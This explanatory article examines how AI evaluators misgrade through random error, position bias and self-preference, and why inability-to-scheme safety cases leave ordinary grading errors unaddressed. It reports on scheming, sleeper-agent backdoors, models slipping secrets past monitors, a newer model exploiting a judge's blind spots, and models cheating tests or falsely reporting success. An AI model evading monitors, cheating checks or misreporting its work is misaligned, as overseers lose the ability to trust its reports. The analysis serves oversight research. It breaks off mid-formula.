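# Misgrading by AI evaluators that requires no strategic capability

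## What AI evaluators do and how their grades go wrong

An AI evaluator, or judge, is a language model used to score, compare or approve a model's output, sometimes its own. Developers and testers adopted judges because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) spent $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimate that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. The grades are often decent. On MT-Bench, an early and widely used test of judging, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 80 to 85% of the time, according to figures Yang and colleagues quote, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

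A judge's principals are the people or organisation it grades for. Their standard determines the correct grade, and a judge misgrades when it gives a different one. Misgrading has several possible causes, and a precaution against one may not address the others.

### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

Most judges are ordinary chat models given a prompt with instructions, the task and the answer to grade, often along with a rubric (a list of criteria) or a reference answer. Leaving information out of the prompt can also affect the grade. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, explains how it ranks models in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One of its benchmarks asks questions about long professional documents. The judge receives the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document or the name of the model that answered. If the answer misquotes the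 document on a point the criterion does not cover, the judge has little information with which to detect the error.

AI judges grade in two formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge grades one answer on its own. Under a prompt printed in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge must give a whole number from 0 to 100, with no explanation, and is told to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. In stricter versions, the judge gives only a pass or a fail. In pairwise comparison, the judge gets two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used a pairwise prompt for summaries. The judge sees the source text, then the two summaries under the headings Assistant A and Assistant B, and must reply with a single letter: A, B, or C for a tie.

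A pairwise verdict doesn't show whether either answer is good. Deciding whether a piece of work is good enough therefore requires a pointwise grade, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives rubric-based grading and educational feedback as examples. Comparisons are better suited to ranking. With enough of them, a tester can compute Elo ratings like those used in chess. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) found that rankings built this way agree strongly with rankings by accuracy where the true answers are available. This agreement is weaker evidence that any single verdict is right, since errors on individual pairs can cancel out in a ranking.

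### Where developers and testers use judges

The most visible use of AI evaluators is scoring benchmarks. For HLE-Diamond, a difficult exam of 1,000 questions, Artificial Analysis has the model GPT-5.6 Luna compare each answer with the official one. For a benchmark of office projects, it uses both pass-or-fail checks on single submissions and comparisons between two. Each verdict comes from a panel of three judges made by different companies, so that no company's models are graded only by a judge that favors them.

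Judges also supply rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A simple program can do the scoring if the task has a checkable result. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, says that for other tasks the model being trained also does the scoring, using rubrics. DeepSeek trains the model's judging alongside its other abilities and reports that it therefore needs only a small amount of human annotation. A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in a ranking of models, because the trained model learns from them.

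The most important use here is safety review, in which a judge checks another model's work for faults or signs of misbehaviour before people rely on it. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) described using one of its Claude models to review proposed changes to substantial parts of its shared code. The model looked for common errors, obvious security holes and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effect. At the time of the report, Anthropic was extending this kind of review to more of its code.

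### Gold labels and false passes

To check whether a judge grades correctly, its principals need a trusted verdict that does not depend on the judge, called a gold label. A gold label can come from an answer key, a test that runs the code, or careful human review.

A data analysis benchmark from Artificial Analysis uses an answer key to correct one kind of judging error. People write a reference answer to each question, and a judge marks each submitted answer right or wrong against it. A program then compares the numbers. If the submitted number equals the reference at the required precision, the program records a pass even if the judge marked the answer wrong. The program never changes a pass to a fail, so it doesn't correct a judge that accepts a wrong number.

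That second error is the more worrying one for safety review. The false pass rate is the share of bad outputs that a judge approves, and overall accuracy can hide it almost completely. Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 code changes, of which 50 contain a serious fault. It approves 940 of the 950 sound changes and 20 of the 50 faulty ones. Its verdicts match the gold labels 97% of the time, compared with 95% for a judge that approves everything, but its false pass rate is 40%.

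Judges can also pass answers with obvious flaws. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies a failure in rubric-based training called "vacuous credit", in which judges give high marks on a criterion when the answer is missing the information or action the criterion requires.

### Why a judge should see each pair twice

Pairwise comparison has its own well-documented weakness, position bias, which is a tendency to choose the first or the second answer regardless of what it says. For example, a tester shows a judge summary X as Assistant A and summary Y as Assistant B, and the judge replies "B", so Y wins. The tester then swaps the summaries, and the judge replies "B" again, so X wins. The judge picked the second slot both times, but either verdict alone would have looked like an opinion about the summaries.

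Zhang and colleagues put this into a simple model. Let θ stand for how much the judge prefers X to Y on their content, and β for the pull of the first slot (negative if the judge leans toward the second). Leaving ties aside, the log-odds that the judge picks X are

- 2θ + 2β when X comes first,
- 2θ − 2β when X comes second.

Adding the two and dividing by four gives θ. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by four gives β. With only one order, the tester can find the sum θ + β but not θ or β separately.

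As a hypothetical example, suppose θ is 0.3, a mild preference for X, and β is −1, a lean toward the second slot. When X comes first, the log-odds are −1.4 and the judge picks X about 20% of the time. When X comes second, the log-odds are 2.6 and it picks X about 93% of the time. A tester who only showed X first would report that Y is clearly better, even though the judge mildly prefers X on content.

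*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common rule for such cases, which is to judge each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts disagree. With the numbers above, and treating the two runs as independent, roughly three-quarters of pairs would end as ties. In the rest, X would win more than three times as often as Y. The rule therefore gets the direction right, but it requires twice as many judgments. Artificial Analysis avoids the extra judgments in one of its rankings by assigning the labels A and B at random. Over thousands of comparisons, position then favours no particular model, though the order may still decide any single verdict.

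The size of position bias depends heavily on the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a test on 1,120 pairs of answers that counted how often a verdict failed to reverse when the answers were swapped. The failure rate was 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, all small or inexpensive models. These rates include chance flips as well as position bias, so they are probably upper limits on position bias. The Qwen model has half as many parameters as the Llama model but failed much less often, so size alone does not determine the failure rate.

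Zhang and colleagues had three judges compare pairs of summaries in both orders, then looked at the cases where the verdict depended on the order to see which position the judges favored.

| Judge | Order-dependent cases | Chose first slot both times | Chose second slot both times | Other inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
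| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The estimate of β for Claude Haiku 4.5 is about −2.35, which means that when two summaries are equally good, the odds are about 110 to 1 that it prefers the one shown second. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is close enough to zero that the model may not favour either position.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, and *DIAL* (2026) likewise describes it as varying with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. A test on easy pairs could therefore understate a judge's bias. Pointwise scoring does not fully avoid the problem, since *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that the order of a rubric's score options or criteria also shifts the grades.

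### Random error, consistent error and deliberate misgrading

A judge that approves a code change containing a serious fault may have made a random error. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a pass on one run and a fail on the next. These errors fall in both directions, and averaging over several runs reduces them. Yang and colleagues score answers from 0 to 10 in quarter-point steps and treat a gap of a quarter-point or less as measurement noise. Their two judges gave an answer exactly the same score only 16.7% of the time but came within one point of each other 91.4% of the time. Some of this disagreement may come from a consistent difference in how the two judges grade, which averaging over repeated runs would not remove.

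An AI judge can make an error in the same direction whenever the same conditions recur, without any plan to do so. Position bias is one example. Zhang and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from word choice, and the judges still preferred the second slot. Running such a judge a hundred times on the same prompt produces the same mistake a hundred times, and the agreement among the runs may look like confidence. Other examples are vacuous credit and self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above others' of equal quality. None of these errors requires the judge to have a goal or to know anything about its situation. They occur because a feature of the input, such as a slot or a familiar style, affects the grade even though the principals' standard gives it no weight.

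In deliberate misgrading, by contrast, the judge gives the wrong grade to further a goal that it hides from its principals. It might approve the faulty change because it wants to weaken the monitoring of AI systems and the fault would do so. This would be scheming, which *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines as an AI system "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". The system's goals must differ from those its developers intended, it must actively conceal them, and it must carry out multi-step plans to achieve them rather than merely react. Earlier writers used the word only for conduct during training, but this definition also covers a system already in use. The paper's list of threats includes a model that underperforms in tests of its dangerous abilities to look safer, and a model that slips crucial flaws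 into safety research. A judge that knowingly passed such research would fit the same pattern.

A single wrong approval looks the same whether it comes from random error, consistent bias or scheming, so telling them apart takes further testing. Repeating the prompt reveals random error. Swapping the order of the answers, or comparing many verdicts with gold labels, reveals consistent bias, provided that the test material resembles the real work. A scheming judge is harder to catch with these tests because it may grade honestly whenever the material looks like a test.

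### An older model grading a newer one

A developer might use its newest model for a lot of safety-relevant work. The model changes the code that monitors other AI systems, runs safety tests and drafts reports on them, all faster than the staff can read. The developer therefore has one of its older, smaller models grade the work. Work that passes goes ahead, and a person checks anything the older model flags.

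Using an older, smaller model from the same developer as the judge has several advantages. If the newest model graded its own work, any hidden aim in the work could also affect the grading. Using a competitor's model would mean sending confidential code to that competitor. Small judges are cheap, and *Autorubric* (2026) puts the cost of using Gemini 3 Flash preview to supply the rewards for 50 training steps at about $12. The developer has had longer to learn how the older model behaves, both in research and in ordinary use.

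When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 for signs of misalignment in 2025, it used an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to run or score several of the evaluations, sometimes alone and sometimes alongside other models. Sonnet 3.7 also powered the automated code review early in Opus 4's deployment, until newer models replaced it, including Opus 4 itself for a time. Anthropic judged that a simple automated monitor, even one based on a much weaker model than Opus 4, would probably catch most of the failures it was worried about.

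In tests designed to elicit scheming-like behaviour, Sonnet 3.7 was "quite poor" at the subtlety that scheming requires. But Anthropic used that finding mainly as a clue to what the similar Opus 4 could do. Anthropic trusted Sonnet 3.7 as an evaluator primarily because of dozens of hours of human review, and to a lesser extent because the model behaved consistently in real deployment.

The developer in the example concludes that its older model will not misgrade on purpose, because the model seems unable to plan a deception and keep it hidden. The developer therefore relies on the grades with little further checking. This is an inability argument, meaning an inference that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks a capability that the harm would require.

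## What an inability argument rules out

The developer may be right that its older model cannot plan a deception and still be wrong to rely on its grades, because a judge can approve bad work for other reasons. A formula from Balesni and colleagues makes the gap easy to see. They propose it for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome. It splits the risk from scheming into three factors:

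P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it will)

The first factor is the probability that the system has the abilities scheming requires. The second is the probability that a system with those abilities will at some point covertly pursue misaligned goals. The third is the probability that such an attempt leads to the outcome the developer wants to avoid.

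Because the factors multiply, a developer only needs to show that one is close to zero. Balesni and colleagues don't think a case can rest mainly on the second factor yet, since researchers disagree about whether and how anyone can show that an AI system has the right goals. A low third factor means either that the system is too weak to do the damage or that the safeguards hold up against a team trying hard to beat them. The developer's argument about its older model targets the first factor, and its evidence would be capability tests that the model fails.

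To scheme when it has a goal and a strong incentive to do so, a system must be able to realise that someone with opposing goals has influence over it through oversight. It must also be able to plan and carry out a response, such as playing along for now, evading or disabling the oversight, or changing the other party's goals.

A model that can do all this when it writes out its reasoning may also be unable to do it when it has to answer at once. Balesni and colleagues accept inability in the intended setting as enough. Many judges reply with a single letter or number, so the argument may hold for a model used as a judge but not for the same model used as an agent. The short reply doesn't make the grades more accurate, and may make them less so, because the judge can't work through a difficult piece of code before answering.

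### Harm that the formula leaves out

Suppose the tests are convincing and the first factor for the older model is zero. The product, which is the probability of harm from scheming, is then also zero, and the developer can stop worrying that the judge will deceive it. The judge might still let a faulty change through because it misread the code, or because it tends to prefer whichever version it sees second. Setting a factor to zero does not reduce the harm from these errors, because the product does not include it.

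In an invented example, the older model reviews 5,000 code changes a year, of which 100 contain a serious fault. Its false pass rate is 5%, so it approves five of the faulty changes. Each of those has a 1% chance of causing an unacceptable outcome, so the chance of at least one such outcome in the year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The developer estimates a 20% chance that the older model can scheme, a 10% chance that it will if it can, and a 25% chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance of successful scheming.

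| Invented example | Risk from the judge's scheming | Risk from its ordinary errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any testing | 0.5% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Tests show that the judge cannot scheme | 0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| The developer instead cuts the false pass rate to 1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

With different numbers, scheming could be the larger risk, and the inability tests would remove most of the total risk. Either way, the tests do not reduce the risk from ordinary errors, and that risk could grow if the developer responds to the tests by checking the grades less.

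Balesni and colleagues recognise a limit of this kind. They explicitly add the assumption that a system unable to scheme is also highly unlikely to cause the sort of outcome that scheming might cause. They describe one way this assumption could fail, using the "sleeper agent" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions. Such a model doesn't need to be able to devise the plan, because the people who trained it already have. Someone could likewise train a judge to approve any change containing a certain phrase. Balesni and colleagues suggest strict security around training data as one defence, and say that a comprehensive safety case should address harm from models that cannot scheme. An ordinary grading error is even further from scheming, since nobody planned it.

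The judge's ordinary errors also affect the risk from the model it grades. In the newest model's version of the formula, the third factor is the chance that a deliberate flaw leads to disaster, which depends partly on whether the judge, an older model, detects the flaw. If the newest model were scheming, it could learn which faults the judge tends to miss and hide its flaw among them. The judge's error would still be unintentional, even though the newest model had exploited it.

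### DeepMind's case

In 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a full inability argument of this type in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argue that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm without two abilities. The first is stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, at roughly the 95th percentile of human skill. The second is basic situational awareness, which means that the model knows enough about itself and its circumstances to use that knowledge in pursuit of a goal.

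The evaluation suite has five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works as an email assistant with a secret goal of making its user miss a meeting, and it has to remove the evidence. In another, it has to slip confidential information past an imperfect monitor. The awareness tests place the model on a simulated computer with an obstacle in its way. For example, it may need a database tool that someone has disabled, and it has to discover this and edit its own configuration file to re-enable it. The tests measure whether a model can do these things, not whether it is inclined to.

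Phuong and colleagues ran the tests on seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic used to help audit Claude Opus 4. They report that models passed two of the five stealth tests and three of the eleven awareness tests. They are less confident in the results for models other than Gemini because they reused the prompts that had worked best for Gemini.

Under Phuong and colleagues' rule, the safety case holds as long as a model passes fewer than 80% of the tests in at least one of the two groups. A model could therefore pass all eleven awareness tests and three of the stealth tests and still count as unable to cause severe harm. They acknowledge that the exact thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

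One of the stealth tests that models passed involved real people making a hiring decision. They almost always chose the better candidate when they had no assistant or a neutral one, but chose the weaker candidate in 35% to 56% of trials when the assistant was secretly trying to mislead them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were at least as effective at misleading them as human researchers were, and the smaller Flash did about as well as Pro. Developers should therefore be careful about inferring from a model's size or price that it cannot mislead people.

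Even if the DeepMind argument is sound, it shows little about how well a model grades. The sixteen tests measure how well a model evades oversight or works out its own circumstances, and a model that fails all of them could still be a good or terrible code reviewer.

### Severe harm without stealth

Six outside reviewers spent three months examining DeepMind's safety case. In their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Stephen Barrett and colleagues dispute the claim that severe harm requires stealth. They looked for examples of ordinary mistakes that had caused enormous losses under ordinary oversight, and they give two.

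On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the United Kingdom alone were $2 billion or more. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, the normal controls failed to stop a bad change to an important system, and nobody had to hide anything for that to happen.

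CrowdStrike is the stronger example because it meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, while Knight Capital does not. They define severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind could also reply that both incidents were accidents, while its argument is about deliberate harm. Human oversight might stop nearly all saboteurs and still let some accidents through.

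That reply defends the narrow claim about scheming, but it does not help a developer who wants to rely on a judge's approvals, because they care whether a faulty change gets through, whatever the reason. Both incidents began with a change that someone should have stopped, and stopping such changes is the judge's job in the running example.

The reviewers also trace the routes by which an AI system inside a company could cause severe harm, and conclude that "mundane unreliability" could cause such harm without any misalignment. In one gradual route, staff come to rely too much on AI, the company's safety systems weaken, and a later model exploits the weakness. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind meant its case to cover harm from mistakes. If people with wide experience of safety engineering could not tell, a developer reading the case quickly could easily take it to cover more than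 it does.

The reviewers found the test results on scheming itself less decisive than the case needs. In their view, the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use, where it might have other tools and more accumulated context. They reached the same conclusion about situational awareness. They also said that DeepMind did not rule out that the models had deliberately underperformed.

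The safety case also depends on assumptions about oversight. Phuong and colleagues expect AI systems to face the same kinds of checks as human employees, including code review. If a developer hands code review to an AI judge, the judge becomes part of that oversight. A high false pass rate would then weaken the safety case for the newest model, even if the judge itself could never scheme.

### A separate budget for mistakes

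Two of the people involved in the review later worked on a safety case that sets aside part of the permitted risk for mistakes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company, RobotCorp, that makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. The top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

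The safety case divides that risk as follows:

- human malice gets 1 in 20,000,
- scheming by the agent gets 1 in 40,000,
- mistakes get 1 in 40,000.

The three shares add up to 1 in 10,000. Adding them works only if every harmful scenario belongs to exactly one category, so a scenario with several causes counts under its main cause. This rule could be hard to apply. If the newest model hides a flaw and the judge unintentionally misses it, it isn't obvious which cause is the main one. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the rule on mixed cases.

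The budget for mistakes is only a placeholder so far. The argument that mistakes will stay within it belongs to a separate safety case, which the project did not write, and the paper doesn't explain why the overall figure should be 1 in 10,000. Still, the placeholder shows that someone has yet to make that argument. The developer in the running example has no budget for mistakes, so it can easily take reassuring evidence about scheming as reassurance about every kind of failure.

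A budget also shows how accurate a judge would have to be. The invented example from earlier had 25 seriously faulty changes in three months and a 1% chance that each approved fault causes an unacceptable outcome. To keep the risk from mistakes below 1 in 40,000, the judge could approve no more than about 1 in 10,000 faulty changes. Few developers would trust any single reviewer, human or AI, to be that reliable, so most would need other safeguards. RobotCorp plans to put hard physical limits on its robots, which would protect people from bad code whether it came from scheming or a mistake.

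Barrett and colleagues also argue that DeepMind's inability case is a control case, which depends on safeguards around the model. A customer who buys the model doesn't get DeepMind's oversight with it. Barrett and colleagues expect to remove the inability argument from future versions of the RobotCorp case. They doubt that such arguments will remain viable for the most capable systems, citing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If they are right, inability arguments will be viable mainly for weaker models, including the older ones that developers use as judges.

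### Are unplanned errors milder?

A developer might accept all this and still think that unplanned errors matter much less than deliberate ones. A scheming judge would approve the most damaging flaws at the worst possible moment and hide what it had done, whereas an honest judge's errors should be roughly random, mostly involve minor faults, and not be deliberately hidden.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) gives this view some support. He argues that missing an act of sabotage will generally have worse consequences than missing an ordinary error, because the saboteur designs it to undermine safety. But he also notes that relying on poor safety research is dangerous whatever made it poor. The invented numbers above already include this difference in harm, with a 25% chance of disaster from a scheming judge and only 1% from an honest approval of a faulty change.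 Ordinary errors still account for most of the risk because there are more of them.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluation when the AI systems are not scheming. Developers can study how a model behaves on tasks where they can check the answers, and use that to predict its behaviour where they can't. He thinks this behavioural science can be "extremely powerful", even without much understanding of the model's inner workings. Companies also need reliable evaluation to automate profitable work, so he expects a lot of money and effort to go into improving it. Scheming would weaken both reasons for hope. A scheming model could interfere with the tests, hold back its best work, or make safety research harder to evaluate than other fields.

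His optimism has limits, some of which apply directly to judges. He says evaluation can fail without scheming, for example through reward hacking, where a model gets a good grade by cheating, or through what he calls cluelessness, where the evaluator has no idea what to make of an output. He is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof, and most worried about research they can judge only by thinking about it. Safety cases belong at least partly to the second group, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

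Carlsmith also observes that people who evaluate a colleague's work usually have good reason to believe the colleague is trying to do it well. Such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system. A sound inability argument provides some of it by showing that the judge isn't secretly working against its principals, but it doesn't show whether the judge is good at finding faults.

In the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one commenter raised a difficulty that doesn't depend on scheming. When an AI system says a paper is missing something, a person can usually check the claim, but they have no comparable way to confirm that nothing is missing when the system says the paper looks good. Carlsmith answered that other fields face much the same problem and have strong commercial reasons to solve it. The running example makes the problem worse than it needs to be, because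 a person reviews only the work the older model flags and so will catch its wrong rejections but not its wrong approvals.

### When errors are hard to notice

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are less hopeful than Carlsmith. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that AI systems could produce badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour in the real world.

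Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why people may find errors in AI research harder to notice than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes the errors people catch and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. In one hypothetical example, a research agent saves a scheming test as scheming_test.py, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. AI systems can also produce far more work than people can read carefully.

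The first of these reasons answers part of the claim that unplanned errors are milder. An error may be hard to see even though nobody hid it, because the process that produced the work has already removed the visible ones. This can happen with an AI judge if a developer trains a model on the judge's grades or keeps only the work the judge approves. The remaining errors will then tend to be the ones the judge cannot detect. A second judge may not help much if it misses the same kinds of errors.

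Combining results can lead to a wrong conclusion even when each result is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Treated as independent evidence, the papers make the risk look very low, but the true risk is much higher if all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave. A judge could grade each paper correctly and still miss the shared theory, because it sees only one paper at a time.

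Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. both worry most about work that nobody can check by experiment, and both would expect a judge to do better on code with good tests than on a report about overall safety. They differ mainly over whether developers will discover their mistakes in time. Carlsmith expects experiments and commercial pressure to improve evaluation, even of the harder kinds of research. Bowkis et al. reply that in most fields an error eventually shows up when something fails, but an error in a safety assessment may show up only after the company has deployed a dangerous model.

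Neither work settles the question with data, since both are mainly arguments about systems that don't exist yet. Bowkis and colleagues do cite some results from current models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These rates probably overstate how often models do this in everyday work, where most tasks can be completed, but they suggest that a judge will see more misleading work when the tasks are harder.

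### How repeated attempts find the judge's mistakes

Selection can turn a low false pass rate into a high chance of failure. Suppose a judge approves 2% of bad outputs, and its errors on different outputs are independent. If it sees 50 bad outputs, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that it approves at least one is about 64%.

For a false pass rate f and n bad outputs, the general formula is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

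| False pass rate | 1 bad output | 10 bad outputs | 50 bad outputs | 200 bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | more than 99.9% |

The developer in the running example could easily reach 50 attempts on one task. The newest model submits a change to the monitoring code, the older model rejects it, and the newest model revises and resubmits it. If the process stops only at the first approval, it continues after each correct rejection until the older model approves either a sound change or, by mistake, a bad one. The developer then sees one approved change and can't tell how many attempts came before it unless someone has kept a record.

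Whether the first attempt the judge approves is likely to be sound depends on how hard the task is. Suppose only 2% of the newest model's attempts are sound, and the judge approves 95% of sound attempts and 2% of bad ones. Of every 10,000 attempts, about 200 will be sound and 9,800 bad. The judge will approve about 190 of the sound ones and 196 of the bad ones, so slightly more than half of the approved work is bad, even though the judge grades about 98% of attempts correctly. If the task is impossible, all of the approved work is bad.

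The 64% figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the 50 attempts are near copies, the judge will probably treat them all alike. In the extreme case, it approves all of them or none, and the chance that a bad one gets through falls to 2%. If the attempts differ a lot, the chance is closer to 64%.

The false pass rate can also exceed 64%, because the model often learns from the judge's responses. If the older model explains why it rejected a change, the newest model can fix that fault and leave the ones the older model missed. In reinforcement learning, every wrongly approved output makes similar outputs more likely, so the false pass rate can rise during training even if the judge never changes.

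## Separating self-preference from sound judgement

A judge's false pass rate may also depend on whose work it grades, and the obvious case to check is its own work. When a judge picks its own answer over another model's, the verdict could be biased, but it could also be correct, because a strong model often writes the better answer.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the win rates that six models received from AI judges with those they received from people. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. Zheng and colleagues called this possible effect self-enhancement bias, a term from research on social cognition. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because the data were limited and the differences small, Zheng and colleagues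 could not tell whether the bias existed. They also thought a controlled test would be difficult, because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

Raw score comparisons can exaggerate self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each repeatedly choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rate all the selections on a seven-point scale, with no labels showing which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied, the average advantage that judges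 gave themselves fell to 0.003 points. However, the models had not written any of the text they rated, so the experiment could not detect a preference based on writing style.

Another approach is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, again without names. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight favoured their own answers.

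Since every judge ranked the same answers, a model doesn't look biased merely because it writes well. But Ansari and colleagues had no gold labels, so they could not tell which rankings were right. A model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug may write that dose in its answer and then rank the answer highly because the dose looks correct. It would rank another model's answer with the same dose highly for the same reason, so its error would have nothing to do with who wrote the answer.

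### Tasks with an answer key

Gold labels are easiest to get when a program can check the answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses three such benchmarks. MATH500 has 500 maths problems, and MBPP+ has short Python programming tasks that are checked by running the code. The third is a set of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge.

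Eleven models served as judges: five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, four Llama models and two Gemma models. Each judge answered every question and then compared its answer with those of seven other models, which ranged from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judge did not see which model had written which answer, and it replied with A, B or T (for a tie) without reasoning first. Chen and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and counted conflicting picks as a tie.

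To separate bias from quality, Chen and colleagues look only at questions where exactly one of the two answers is right. Self-preference is legitimate when the judge picks its own answer and that answer is right. It is harmful when the judge picks its own answer although it is wrong and the other is right. They measure the two as follows:

- legitimate self-preference ratio = (own answer picked and right) ÷ (own answer picked)
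- harmful self-preference propensity = (own answer picked but wrong) ÷ (own answer wrong)

They calculate both for one opponent at a time and then average over the seven opponents.

The two measures have different denominators, so both can be high at once. In an invented example, exactly one answer is right on each of 200 questions. The judge's own answer is right on 180 and wrong on 20. The judge picks its own answer on 171 of the 180 and 16 of the 20. Of those 187 picks, 171 are correct, so the legitimate ratio is 91%. Yet the judge still picks its own answer 80% of the time when that answer is wrong.

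Chen and colleagues found much the same pattern in Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model they tested.

| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | Picks its own answer, all questions | Share of those picks that are right, where only one answer is | Picks its own answer when it is wrong and the other is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| MMLU | 52.5% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| MBPP+ | 30.7% | 85.1% | 62.7% |

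Most of this model's self-preference was therefore legitimate. Across the eleven judges, the models that answered better also judged better, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the benchmark. But on MATH500 and MMLU, when their own answers were wrong, the better models tended to pick them more often than the weaker models did. Chen and colleagues read this as overconfidence and warn that a strong judge could dismiss better answers from other models.

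The 86% is an unweighted average of seven rates, one per opponent. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer every time against five of the opponents, but only 53% of the time against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. The 100% rates probably rest on very few problems, because a 72-billion-parameter model rarely fails a problem that a much weaker model solves. A strong model also doesn't necessarily have a high harmful rate. Llama-3.3-70B had nearly the same legitimate ratio on MATH500, 96.6%, but picked its own wrong answers only 34.3% of the time.

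Many of the tasks that developers give to judges have no answer key. For those tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses gold judgements as a proxy for an answer's true quality and subtracts them from the scores the judge gives its own answers. The difference measures how much the judge overrates its own answers.

An average excess can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a judge writes the better answer on 60 of 100 questions and picks itself 60 times. The excess is zero, but the judge may have picked itself on 45 of the questions it deserved to win and 15 of those it deserved to lose. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express this as a formula:

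excess = (1 − a) × h − a × (1 − m)

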